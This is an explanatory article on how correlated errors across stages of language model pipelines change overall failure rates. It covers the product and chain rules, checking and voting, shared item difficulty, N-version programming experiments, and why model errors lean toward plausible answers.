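# Correlated errors in multi-step language model pipelines and their effect on overall failure rates

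## What does multiplying the success rates of the stages assume?

A language model pipeline passes a task through several language model calls, each working on the previous call's output. Developers split tasks this way because a single call may not have room for all the source material, and because narrow instructions are easier to write and test than broad ones. Splitting also adds places for mistakes. To estimate how often the whole pipeline fails, developers often multiply the measured success rates of the calls and subtract the product from one. This is only right if the calls fail independently, and there is reason to doubt that they do. Language model errors tend toward plausible, commonly held content, so two calls can make similar mistakes on the same material. Such errors are *correlated*, and they can make the overall failure rate higher or lower than the estimate, depending on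 how the calls fit together.

### A pipeline for 200 trial reports

Take an invented example. A health agency holds 200 reports, each on a separate clinical trial of the same blood pressure drug, and wants one overview of what the trials found. It builds a pipeline with four parts:

1. Extraction reads one report and notes down its main finding (say, that the drug lowered blood pressure by 8 points more than a placebo did), with the dose and the kind of patient.
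2. Summarising turns those notes into two sentences.
3. Merging combines the 200 summaries into one overview, with a line for each report.
4. Checking compares each line with the original report and rewrites the line where the two disagree.

Each part is a *stage*, which is one language model call or one fixed program that takes the previous output and produces the next. An *item* is one unit of work that passes through the pipeline. Here, each item is the finding of one report, so the agency has 200 items. Scoring them requires a *gold label* for each, which is the answer that counts as correct, usually because people who read the source decided on it.

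The *clean-input error rate* of a stage is the share of items it gets wrong when all its input is correct. To measure it for the merging stage, the agency would feed in 200 summaries that people had already verified and count the wrong output lines. The *end-to-end failure rate* is the share of items whose final output is wrong. To measure it, the agency would have to run all four stages on the raw reports, compare every final line with its gold label, and repeat the process whenever any stage changes. The agency may be tempted to avoid this work by calculating the end-to-end rate from the stage rates.

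### The product rule

The *product rule* estimates end-to-end success by multiplying the success rates of the stages. If each of the four stages is right on 95% of items, the estimate is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.81, and the agency should expect about 37 wrong lines among its 200. With ten such stages, the estimate drops to 0.60. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) applies the same rule to longer workflows and calculates that, at 99% per step, 90.4% of ten-step runs succeed but only 36.6% of hundred-step runs do.

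*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives an upper bound on the success rate that is easy to calculate mentally. If each of N stages fails with probability ε, independently of the rest, and the answer is right only when every stage is, then the probability of success is (1 − ε)ᴺ, which is at most exp(−εN). For ten stages that each fail 5% of the time, the bound is exp(−0.5), or about 0.61, and the exact value is about 0.60. Success therefore depends roughly on εN, the expected number of errors, so halving the error rate allows about twice as many stages at the same success rate.

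The rule is much older than language models. Reliability engineers apply it to a *series system*, a machine that works only if every component works, and some call it Lusser's law after the engineer Robert Lusser. The US Department of Defense's reliability handbook credits what was probably the first reliability model to the V-1 missile team of the Second World War, who built on a theory by Eric Pieruschka. *How can you evaluate reliability from the "bottom-up"?*, published by the US standards institute NIST, attaches two conditions to the series model: components fail independently, and the first failure brings down the system. That is reasonable for a lot of machinery, since a gearbox, for example, can't repair a dead engine.

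### Three assumptions

Multiplying the stages' success rates to estimate a pipeline's overall success rate assumes that failures at different stages are independent and that no later stage repairs an error. It also assumes that each stage succeeds as often inside the pipeline as it does when tested alone.

Independence means that one stage's failure on an item doesn't change the probability that another stage fails on it. Suppose 20 of the agency's reports are poor scans with the main result in an appendix. Extraction will fail more often on those 20, and checking probably will too, because it has to read the same pages.

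The chain rule of probability shows exactly what the product rule leaves out. The chance that all four stages succeed is always

The probability that all four stages succeed is P(1 succeeds) × P(2 succeeds, given 1 did) × P(3 succeeds, given 1 and 2 did) × P(4 succeeds, given 1, 2 and 3 did).

The probability that every stage succeeds equals the product of each stage's success rate given that the earlier stages succeeded. This identity holds however the failures are related, and *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) uses it for questions that take several reasoning steps to answer. The product rule replaces each conditional rate with one measured in a separate test, which is safe only if the two rates are equal. ReliaWiki's *RBDs and Analytical System Reliability* gives hardware engineers the same warning that the calculation needs conditional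 probabilities when one component's failure changes the failure rates of others.

Some people who apply the formula to language models add this caveat. In *Toward Epistemic Stability*, which covers industrial uses such as diagnosing building equipment, Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026) point out that when a model misreads a constraint early in a long response, everything that depends on the constraint tends to fail together. They say the chance of a fully correct output can be lower than the product, or higher when one correct early step determines many later ones. They call the formula an "intuition pump" and did not estimate the correlation. *GraphFlow* (2026) includes a similar caveat for clinical workflows. Shared outages make failures coincide, while retries and human fallback undo some of them, so actual rates "can be worse or better" than the formula predicts.

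Those retries break the assumption that errors are permanent. So does the checking stage in the agency's pipeline, which is there to correct earlier errors. A later stage can also repair an error without being designed to. For example, if extraction drops a minus sign but the rest of the notes make the direction of the effect clear, the summarising stage may restore the sign.

The chain rule multiplies each stage's success rate on items that every earlier stage got right, which is close to what a separate test on clean input measures. Stages inside a pipeline also receive flawed input, which can lower their success rates. But if nothing ever repairs an error, this doesn't change the number of failed items, because an item that arrives wrong has already failed.

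When a stage receives correct inputs from the pipeline, its success rate is close to its rate on a separate test, but not the same. Items that pass the early stages may be easier than average. A correctly extracted note can still be less detailed than the notes people prepared for the test, or oddly formatted. Items can also affect one another. When the merging stage combines 200 findings, a wrong summary of one trial can cause an error in the line about another.

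*Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) tested models on a data analysis, carried out either from one prompt as a single script or from several prompts with a separate script for each step. Google's Gemini Flash 3 completed 100% of the single-prompt runs and 0% of the multi-step runs, all of which stopped at step 2 because of a mishandled file path. The model could evidently write the analysis, but splitting it into separate scripts exposed a problem that the single script did not. Because every multi-step run failed for the same reason, rerunning the pipeline would not have helped. *Planner-as-Router* (2026) gives weak evidence of how large the error from multiplying can be. In its small, confounded pilot, one system reached 25.0% end-to-end accuracy, while multiplying the stage success rates predicted 77.5%.

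### LeCun's argument about length

The best-known use of the formula in AI applies it to single tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and an *autoregressive* model writes one token at a time, each based on those already written. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University and, at the time, also at Meta, argued that this method is doomed for long answers. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, credits the argument to a 2022 paper by LeCun. LeCun presented the formula itself in his opening statement at the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness' debate *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?* on 24 March 2023.

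LeCun also made this argument in a thread reproduced on a Japanese notes page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*. If any one token has probability ε of leaving the tree of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. He thinks training can reduce ε but cannot eliminate the problem. In his slides for a Harvard lecture a year later, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), he calls it "not fixable (without a major redesign)". Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) calculate in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that with an error rate of 1% per token, the chance of at least one error within 200 tokens is about 0.86.

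Critics usually accept the algebra in LeCun's formula but dispute its assumptions. Miranda lists them (the same error probability at every position, independent errors, no recovery) and treats them as empirical questions. He proposes a chain with two states, on track and off track, in which a model that has gone off track has some probability of returning at each step. Suppose the model goes off track with probability 5% per step and returns with probability 20%. After ten steps it is on track 81% of the time, compared with 60% under LeCun's formula. After a hundred steps the figures are 80% and 0.6%, because recovery makes the decline level off. Whether real systems recover at anything like that rate has to be measured.

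LeCun seems to accept part of this. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that he called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. By September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, his slide included the words "assuming independence of errors", though it still drew the same conclusion.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) disputes the assumption that the error rate is constant. It claims that a few *key tokens* carry most of the risk, so the chance of a correct answer is about (1 − ε_key)ᵏ × (1 − ε_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, with k key tokens out of n and a much smaller error rate ε_non for the rest. This is still a product of independent factors. Separating the two kinds of token helps only if k grows more slowly than n, so that hard decisions do not increase in proportion to the answer's length. By the same reasoning,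 the number of stages in a pipeline is a poor guide to risk by itself, since a stage that only reformats text adds little to it.

Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the formula uses each token's error rate given a correct beginning, so it describes a model that usually predicts the right next token but sometimes makes a mistake. A program around such a model could detect the mistake, backtrack and try again. They worry more about tasks that require looking ahead, because training can leave the model inaccurate on them even after a correct beginning, and backtracking can't fix that.

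The assumptions behind multiplying success rates are easier to test for pipeline stages than for individual tokens. It is hard to say when a single token is an error, because a paragraph can be right in many wordings, but a stage has gold labels that let a developer test the assumptions directly. Pipelines also have fewer steps. Over four stages the exponential decline in the success rate is mild, and a false assumption can change the result as much as the decline does.

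### Chain, check and aggregate

Even without correlated errors, the figure of 37 wrong lines is mistaken, because it comes from treating all four of the agency's stages as a *chain*, in which every stage must succeed. Only extraction, summarising and merging form a chain. Together they get 0.95³ of the lines right, about 86%, and pass roughly 29 wrong ones to the checking stage.

A *check* works differently, because it lets an error through only if an earlier stage made the error and the check then misses it. The engineering counterpart is a parallel system, which Hillier, an operations research textbook, defines as one that fails only if all its components fail. Suppose the checking stage also has a 95% success rate, meaning that it repairs 95% of the wrong lines and leaves 95% of the right ones alone. It then misses one or two of the 29 wrong lines and introduces errors into eight or nine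 of the 171 right ones. That leaves 10 wrong lines at the end instead of 37, with the same four rates of 95%. The figure of 10 still assumes independence, meaning that the check is as good at repairing lines that earlier stages got wrong as it would be at repairing any other wrong line.

Often, though, nobody reads the overview line by line. The agency may only want an *aggregate* over many items, such as whether most of the trials found a benefit. NIST describes a rough counterpart, the "r out of n" system, which works as long as at least r of its n components do. If 130 of the 200 trials really found a benefit, 10 wrong lines cannot overturn the majority, whatever the direction of the errors. Direction matters a good deal for an average effect, because errors in both directions partly cancel, while errors that all overstate the drug's benefit add up. Including more reports will not cancel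 them out.

At the other extreme, some outputs, such as the bill of materials that Freeman and colleagues mention, are worthless unless every item is right. The items themselves then form a chain. If each line has a 95% chance of being correct and errors are independent, a 200-line overview would be entirely correct about once in 28,500 attempts.

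## Does correlation between stages raise or lower the overall failure rate?

The effect of correlation depends on how the stages are combined. In a chain where every stage must succeed, correlated failures usually lower the overall failure rate, provided that each stage's own failure rate stays the same. When one stage checks another, correlated failures raise the overall rate, because errors survive on the items that both stages get wrong. The effect is harder to determine when one stage passes errors to the next, because those errors change the stages' failure rates as well as the correlation.

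### Two stages that each fail on 10% of items

Suppose two stages, A and B, each make a mistake on 10% of items. For each stage, list the items and write 1 where it failed and 0 where it didn't. The *error correlation*, or phi, is the ordinary correlation between the two lists. It is 0 if the failures are unrelated and 1 if the stages fail on exactly the same items. With failure rates p₁ and p₂,

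phi = [P(both fail) − p₁p₂] / √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

When each stage fails on 10% of items, the denominator of phi is 0.09. Both stages fail on 1% of items when phi is 0, and on 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%, when phi is 0.5.

Now put A and B in a chain, and assume that B never repairs A's mistakes. The share of items that come through correctly is

P(both succeed) = 1 − p₁ − p₂ + P(both fail)

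The last term adds back the items on which both stages fail, because subtracting both failure rates counts those items twice. The chain gets 81% of items right when phi is 0 and 85.5% when phi is 0.5, or 162 and 171 correct lines for the agency's 200 reports. Accuracy is higher with correlated errors because B does no further damage by failing on a line that A has already got wrong.

Suppose stage B checks stage A by redoing each item from the original source without seeing A's answer. The pipeline accepts an answer if the two agree and sends the item to a person if they don't. An error gets through only if both stages give the same wrong answer. Among items that both stages get wrong, the fraction where their answers match is the *same-wrong-answer rate*. If there are three possible wrong answers and each is equally likely, the rate is one third. If both stages tend to make the same plausible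 mistake, it might be 0.6. Both figures are illustrative, but researchers have measured the actual rate for many pairs of models.

| | Unrelated failures (phi 0, same wrong answer 1/3) | Correlated failures (phi 0.5, same wrong answer 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81% | 85.5% |
| One right, one wrong | 18% | 9% |
| Both wrong | 1% | 5.5% |
| Both wrong with the same answer | 0.33% | 3.3% |

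Undetected errors rise tenfold, from 0.33% to 3.3% of items. Most of the increase comes from more frequent joint failures, and the rest from a greater chance that two wrong answers match.

About one in 27 of the correlated pair's agreed answers is wrong, compared with one in 244 for the unrelated pair. Developers can't measure this difference without gold labels. If they chose by agreement rate instead, they would pick the worse pair, because the correlated stages agree on 88.8% of items and the unrelated stages on 81.3%. The higher agreement rate also means that the correlated pair sends fewer items to a person.

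### Limits that hold whatever the correlation

In a chain, the stages' failure rates limit how much difference correlation can make. If stage i fails at rate pᵢ, then

1 − (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) ≤ P(all succeed) ≤ 1 − (the largest pᵢ)

The pipeline succeeds least often when no two stages fail on the same item, because each failure then ruins a different item. It succeeds most often when the other stages fail only on items that the weakest stage also gets wrong. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* uses versions of both limits. It bounds the overall failure probability by the sum of the steps' failure probabilities, and it notes that a model can't solve two problems in the same run more often than it solves the harder one.

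For the two 10% stages, the overall success rate must be between 80% and 90%. For four stages that each fail 5% of the time, the range is 80% to 95%, and the product rule gives 81.5%. If the agency accurately knows each stage's overall failure rate, correlation can therefore make the product rule overestimate success by at most 1.5 percentage points or underestimate it by as much as 13.5. The range widens as the number of stages grows. For ten such stages, it is 50% to 95%, and the product rule gives 60%.

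Correlation can raise the failure rate much more when one stage checks another than when every stage must succeed. An error gets past a check only if both stages fail on the same item. If each stage fails on 10% of items, independence predicts that both fail on 1%, but they could fail together on anywhere from 0% to 10%.

### Clean-input rates and overall rates

The conditional rates in the chain rule can differ a lot from the overall ones. At phi 0.5, B fails on 10% of all items, but on 5% of the items A got right and 55% of the items A got wrong. Both stages therefore succeed on 85.5% of items, which is A's 90% times B's 95%. Using B's overall success rate of 90% would incorrectly give 81%.

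So the product rule doesn't need independence if the rates in it are the right conditional ones. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* turns this into a guarantee. Suppose that stage m finishes correctly with probability at least 1 − δₘ whenever all the earlier stages were right. Then a pipeline of J stages succeeds with probability at least

(1 − δ₁) × (1 − δ₂) × … × (1 − δ_J)

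The failures can be correlated in any way. In the paper, each step can check its output and retry, so δ includes both wrong results that pass the check and steps that run out of attempts. The guarantee does not account for repairs, so the pipeline may do better. To guarantee a 95% overall success rate, four equally reliable stages each need a conditional success rate of about 98.7%, and a hundred stages need about 99.95%.

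This condition is demanding, though, because the success rate has to hold for every correct input that the earlier stages might pass on. An average over a test set doesn't establish that. For example, if the extraction stage writes terser notes than those in the summarising stage's test set, the measured rate may be too high even though every note is correct.

### Inherited errors

Two stages can fail on the same item because the item is hard, or because the first stage's mistake causes the second's. An *inherited error* is one that a stage makes because its input was already wrong or incomplete. Stages tend to do worse on such input, so error rates measured on clean input underestimate how often they fail on corrupted input.

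Suppose A fails on 10% of items, and B fails on 10% of correct inputs and on every wrong one. If the developer scores B's output inside the pipeline against gold labels, B is wrong on 19% of items, and phi between A's and B's failures is 0.69. This correlation is stronger than in the earlier example, yet the pipeline still succeeds on 81% of items, the same as if each stage failed independently on 10%. The errors B inherits from A raise its overall failure rate, and the correlation exactly offsets that increase. Multiplying the overall success rates measured inside the pipeline, 90% and 81%, would give 73%, which is too low because it counts A's errors twice.

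Inherited errors push the end-to-end success rate below the product of the clean-input success rates when they spread to items that would otherwise have been right, as they can in the agency's merging stage. If two earlier stages each fail 5% of the time, about 20 of 200 summaries reach the merging stage with errors. If one in four of those also causes the merging stage to garble a neighbouring line, up to five more lines will be wrong. Testing the merging stage on 200 verified summaries would never reveal these extra errors.

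Incomplete input has a similar effect. The extraction step might report a study's main finding correctly but omit that all the patients were over 80. If the gold label covers only the finding, the extracted note counts as correct, and a summary that wrongly applies the result to all adults looks like a new error.

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* also sketches how errors might build up when earlier ones stay in a model's context. It assumes that the failure probability at step t is a baseline q̄, plus a constant c times the sum of the failure probabilities at all earlier steps. This works out as

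q_t ≈ q̄(1 + c)^(t − 1)

With a baseline of 5% and c = 0.2, the failure rate would be 8.6% at the fourth step and 26% at the tenth. These values are invented, because the paper doesn't fit the equation to any data. It presents the equation as a rough approximation. The equation assumes that each error's effect is linear and never fades, and it only makes sense while the predicted probabilities stay below 1.

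Even if the equation were accurate, multiplying its success rates would underestimate how often all ten steps succeed, because runs that have already gone wrong lower the rates for later steps. In the equation, a step that follows only correct steps still fails 5% of the time, so all ten steps succeed in 60% of runs. Multiplying the ten success rates gives 24%.

### Do clustered errors make success less likely than the product?

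Freeman and colleagues claim that clustered errors, such as those that follow from one misread constraint, can push the chance of a fully correct output below the product of the elements' individual probabilities of being correct. In their example, each of ten elements is correct with probability 0.9, so the product is 0.35. The difference between overall and clean-input rates helps in assessing this claim.

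Suppose the model's overall accuracy on each of ten elements is 90%. It misreads a constraint 5% of the time and then gets all ten elements wrong, while its other errors are independent. The 90% includes the misreadings, so its accuracy on each element when it reads the constraint correctly is 0.9/0.95, or about 94.7%. The probability that all ten elements are right is 0.95 × 0.947¹⁰, or about 55%, compared with 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, if all errors were independent.

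If 0.9 is instead the accuracy once the model has read the constraint correctly, all ten elements are right with probability 0.95 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 33%. This is slightly below the product of 35%, as Freeman and colleagues suggest. But each element's overall accuracy is now only 85.5%, and ten independent elements with that accuracy would all be right just 21% of the time. The success rate falls because the model makes more errors, and it would fall further if those errors were independent.

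Their argument therefore mixes the two kinds of rate. They define p as the probability that a single prediction is correct, which is most naturally read as an overall rate. If overall rates are held fixed, a cascade like the one they describe makes a fully correct output more likely.

With two stages, a positive phi always raises the success rate above the product of the stages' success rates, but with three or more, pairwise correlations alone don't determine whether the success rate is above or below that product. For example, suppose three stages each fail on 10% of items, and every pair fails together on the same 1% of items. Each pair fails together as often as it would under independence, but all three stages succeed on only 72% of items, compared with 72.9% under independence. This requires an unusual pattern of failures, and it can't happen if the correlation comes only from some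 items being equally hard for every stage.

### Some items are harder than others

Some items are hard for every stage, and the correlation this causes is called *shared difficulty*. Its mathematics comes from research on *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system takes a majority vote of the programs' outputs. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed that independently developed programs can still fail together.

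Their model starts from all the programs that programmers might write to a given specification. For each possible input x, let θ(x) be the share of those programs that would fail on it. This is the difficulty of the input. Pick two programs at random, and each fails on x with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

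If every input is equally difficult, the variance is zero and the failures are independent. Any variation in difficulty makes joint failures more common, even though the programmers never communicated. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two similar coins under one of two conditions, chosen at random. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under the other 60%. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails together 26% of the time instead of 25%.

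Errors in two language model stages can be correlated because the same items are hard for both. Suppose that both stages fail on 55% of the difficult items, independently of each other, and never fail on the rest. If two in eleven items are difficult, each stage fails on 10% of items overall, and the correlation between their failures (phi) is exactly 0.5. This correlation comes entirely from the mix of items, not from one stage copying the other's mistakes.

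The same algebra explains why chains benefit from correlation. The chance that both stages succeed is the mean of (1 − θ)², which equals the product of the overall success rates plus the variance of θ. The variance therefore adds the same amount to joint success and joint failure. For a chain of four such stages, the product rule predicts 66% success, but the actual figure is 83% because the easy items, nine in every eleven, always pass every stage.

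In a real pipeline, different items may be difficult for different stages. For example, extraction may fail more often on poor scans, and merging on trials with similar names. The covariance of the two stages' difficulties then replaces the variance. This covariance can be close to zero, or negative if the items that are hard for one stage are easy for the other.

In the agency's four-stage pipeline, shared difficulty reduces the number of wrong lines that reach the final check but makes the check less likely to repair them. Suppose 20 of the 200 reports are poor scans, and each stage fails at random on half of those and on no others. Each stage still has a 95% success rate. The first three stages pass on 17 or 18 wrong lines, fewer than the 29 expected if failures were independent. But the check repairs only half of them, so about nine get past it instead of one or two.

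The correlated check misses more errors but spoils fewer correct lines, so 10 lines end up wrong in both cases. When the last stage can rewrite every line, its overall failure rate is the pipeline's final failure rate. If the agency had used the check only to flag doubtful lines for a person, the number of missed errors would have mattered instead, and assuming independence would have understated that number about sixfold.

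Eckhardt and Lee were mainly interested in voting. In one of their hypothetical examples, no program fails on about 99% of inputs, and the average failure probability is 2 in 10,000. If failures were independent, a vote among five programs would bring the failure probability below one in a billion. With shared difficulty, reaching that level takes seventeen programs. On inputs where more than half of all programs would fail, adding programs makes a wrong majority more likely. In another example, using more than seven programs makes the system less reliable than using seven, though still more reliable than a single program.

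These difficulty distributions were guesses, as Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements. They called for experiments, and one was already under way.

### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

At the time, engineers were using pairs of programs in safety-critical systems. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed for too long. Railway signals around Gothenburg turned red if two programs gave different outputs. Such systems are safe only if the two programs rarely make the same mistake.

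*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson gave 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, the same specification for a simplified anti-missile system and told them not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to read simulated radar points, test them against 15 conditions (such as whether certain points fit inside a circle), and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each program also had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment.

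They then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared 241 output values per input with those of a trusted reference program. Six programs never failed, and even the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. At these failure rates, if failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs. This happened on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once.

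The students' mistakes give some idea of why. Four of them assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which isn't quite true at limited precision. More than one checked whether three points lie on a line by testing for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. About half of the faults involved at least two programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder, or that testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. The second possibility matters for pipelines too, because developers who fix the errors they notice may be left with the ones that several stages share.

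In this experiment, Knight and Leveson counted a shared failure whenever two programs were both wrong on the same input, even if their wrong outputs differed. The count therefore shows a high rate of joint failure, but not how often comparing the two outputs would have missed it. The experiment also covered only one small problem, and Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to others. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the work, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about it.

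Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of students. It used the original specification and combined 23 language models with three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently.

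Programs written in different languages often failed on exactly the same inputs. Ron and colleagues could calculate phi for 146 pairs of programs in different languages, and in 81 of those pairs it was exactly 1. Phi is undefined if either program never fails, which ruled out most pairs. The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is larger than necessary if the triangle they form has an obtuse angle.

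Majority voting still reduced failures when Ron and colleagues tried every group of three programs, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. But one very poor program accounted for more than half of the single-program failures, and a vote easily corrects a single outlier. Groups whose members shared the common mistake gained little, and the worst groups failed on 419 inputs, about as many as a typical program with that mistake.

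Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how much correlated failures reduce the benefit of majority voting. Using programs written by twelve models for 224 contest-style problems, they compared the improvement from voting with the improvement expected if failures were independent. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the expected improvement. With three programs, the figure was 43%. When all the programs came from the same model, it fell below 30%.

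Their baseline treats all tests of a program as equally difficult, so ordinary variation in difficulty counts as correlation. Nogueira and colleagues reduce the problem by analysing edge cases separately from standard tests. Joint failures harm voting equally whether they come from difficult inputs or shared misconceptions, but the cause matters when choosing a remedy. For example, using a different model may avoid a shared misconception, but it won't make a poor scan easier to read.

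### Averages over many documents

When a pipeline's final output is an average, correlation between the errors on different items matters more than correlation between stages. Suppose a pipeline takes one number from each of n documents, and the errors in those numbers have standard deviation σ. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is

σ²/n × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The first part is the formula for independent errors. The part with ρ comes from the pairs of documents. Each pair contributes very little, but the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of n, so together they can outweigh everything else.

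With 400 documents and a standard deviation of 10, independent errors give the average a standard error of 0.5. A correlation of only 0.05 between errors raises that to 2.3, about what 19 documents with independent errors would give. Adding more documents hardly helps, because the correlated part of the error doesn't average out. Even with 10,000 documents, the standard error is 2.24.

A correlation like this can arise if something about a run, such as the wording of the prompt, shifts all its readings by the same random amount. The readings would look no more scattered than usual, so the correlation couldn't be detected from their scatter. The usual standard error, calculated from the spread of the 400 numbers, would be about 0.5.

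A shift that is the same in every run is a bias, and averaging over more trials does not reduce it.

Comparisons are less vulnerable to shared errors. Suppose the agency wants the difference between two drugs, with 200 documents on each, and the same shift affects both sets. Subtracting one average from the other removes the shift, and the standard error is 0.97, slightly less than the 1.0 that independent errors would give. The shift cancels only if it is the same for both drugs. If the model overstates the benefits of a well-known drug but reads the trials of an obscure one accurately, the estimated difference includes the full bias.

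## Why do language model errors lean toward plausible and common content?

Language models are trained to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, and so learn which words usually follow others and which doses usually go with which drugs. A model's *prior* for an item is the answer it would give without the source. The common explanation for why errors lean toward plausible and common content is that the model's answer combines this prior with the information in the source, and the prior sometimes outweighs the source. For example, a model that overstates the benefits of a well-known drug was probably trained on many texts that praise the drug.

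### An unusual dose

Bayes' rule describes the combination. For two possible answers,

odds after reading = odds before reading × strength of the evidence

The strength of the evidence is the probability of the text if one answer is true, divided by its probability if the other is true.

Suppose one of the agency's reports describes a trial of a drug at 2.5 mg, when nearly all trials of that drug use 25 mg. The model's prior favours 25 mg by 99 to 1. The decimal point in the report is faint, so the text as the model reads it favours 2.5 mg by only 50 to 1. Combining the two gives odds of 99 to 50 in favour of 25 mg, or a probability of about 66%. With even prior odds, the same reading would have given 2.5 mg a probability of 98%.

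A checking stage with the same prior will probably repeat the mistake. The prior favours 25 mg by 99 to 1, so even if the checker's own reading favours 2.5 mg by 30 to 1 or 80 to 1, it will still choose the same wrong dose.

Using a prior is often sensible, though. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 reports use the unusual dose, and that a reading alone identifies the right dose 50 times out of 51. A stage that ignored the prior would get about 20 reports wrong, nearly all of them ordinary reports that it misread. A stage that combined its reading with the prior would always answer 25 mg and get only 10 wrong, about half as many. But those 10 are all *atypical items*, meaning items whose correct answer differs from the model's prior, and a second stage of the same kind would get the same 10 wrong, so it would catch none of the first stage's errors. Two stages that ignored the prior and misread independently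 would both be wrong on fewer than one report in 1,000.

On a clean typed page, the evidence might favor 2.5 mg by a million to one, and the prior would hardly matter. If this account is right, errors should lean toward the usual answer mainly where the evidence is weak, as in a poor scan or an indirect statement.

### Ciphers with likely and unlikely answers

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao et al., 2023) tested this idea on tasks where the input fully determines the answer, so a prior shouldn't matter. One task was decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one.

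McCoy and colleagues took the likely sentences from a news site. To make less likely ones, they replaced some words with improbable words of the same length, and for the least likely set they also shuffled the word order. Decoding takes the same steps in every case. Some of GPT-4's mistakes replaced odd text with more familiar text, such as "Annabeth" for the invented name "Annathon". But in the same message it changed "Copyright Users" to "Prophetic Users", which is not a common phrase.

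*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in counting. GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when there were 30, but 17% of the time when there were 29, a number people write less often.

The probability of the input affected accuracy less than the probability of the answer. When GPT-4 encoded sentences instead of decoding them, its accuracy was 21% for likely sentences and 11% for unlikely ones. If the same holds for documents, a model is more likely to make errors on a plainly worded report with an unusual finding than on an oddly worded report with an ordinary one.

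A prior can affect a model's output even when only one answer fits the input. McCoy and colleagues argue that a model judges this fit imperfectly, which leaves some probability on wrong answers, and the prior then helps decide among them. They use Bayes' rule to describe the problem a model is trained to solve, and don't claim that the model stores a prior and multiplies it by a likelihood. Models solve this problem only roughly. For example, Ku and colleagues note that the probabilities GPT-4 gives for an event and its opposite often don't add up to 1.

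In *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) looked for the prior's influence inside a small version of Meta's Llama 3. In one example, the model correctly decoded all seven letters of "infidel", one per line, then answered "infield". Telling the model not to rely on its prior knowledge greatly improved accuracy on some tasks. A little extra training, which never included the test answers, helped more consistently. That training helped much less with three-digit multiplication, where no answer is common enough to bias the model. These results suggest that the model often had the evidence it needed but the prior overrode it.

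### Newer models and reasoning models

OpenAI's o1 was an early *reasoning model*, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* that a preview version still decoded only 47% of messages with the least likely answers, compared with 92% of those with the most likely. It also wrote more intermediate text for unlikely answers. It did almost as well on rare versions of common tasks as on the common versions. For example, it formed acronyms from the second letters of words 99.9% of the time, while earlier models had done much worse with second letters than with first letters. When McCoy and colleagues made some of the tasks harder, the difference between common and rare versions returned.

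Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, found a similar difference in GPT-4o. With a shift of three letters, the model decoded all 25 texts made of real words but only 28% of those made of nonsense words. With a shift of nine, the figures were 68% and 32%. They suspect that the model had memorised the encoded forms of some real words, which is a different explanation from a preference for likely answers.

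These models are from 2024, and current ones may decode such ciphers perfectly, especially if they can run a program. Questions in which one detail rules out the familiar answer are closer to the work a pipeline does. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, the usual advice for that distance, even though the car has to be there to be washed. On 500 everyday questions of this sort, error rates ranged from 3.6% for a Gemini model to 36.4% for a DeepSeek model, with GPT at 8.8% and Claude at 16.2%.

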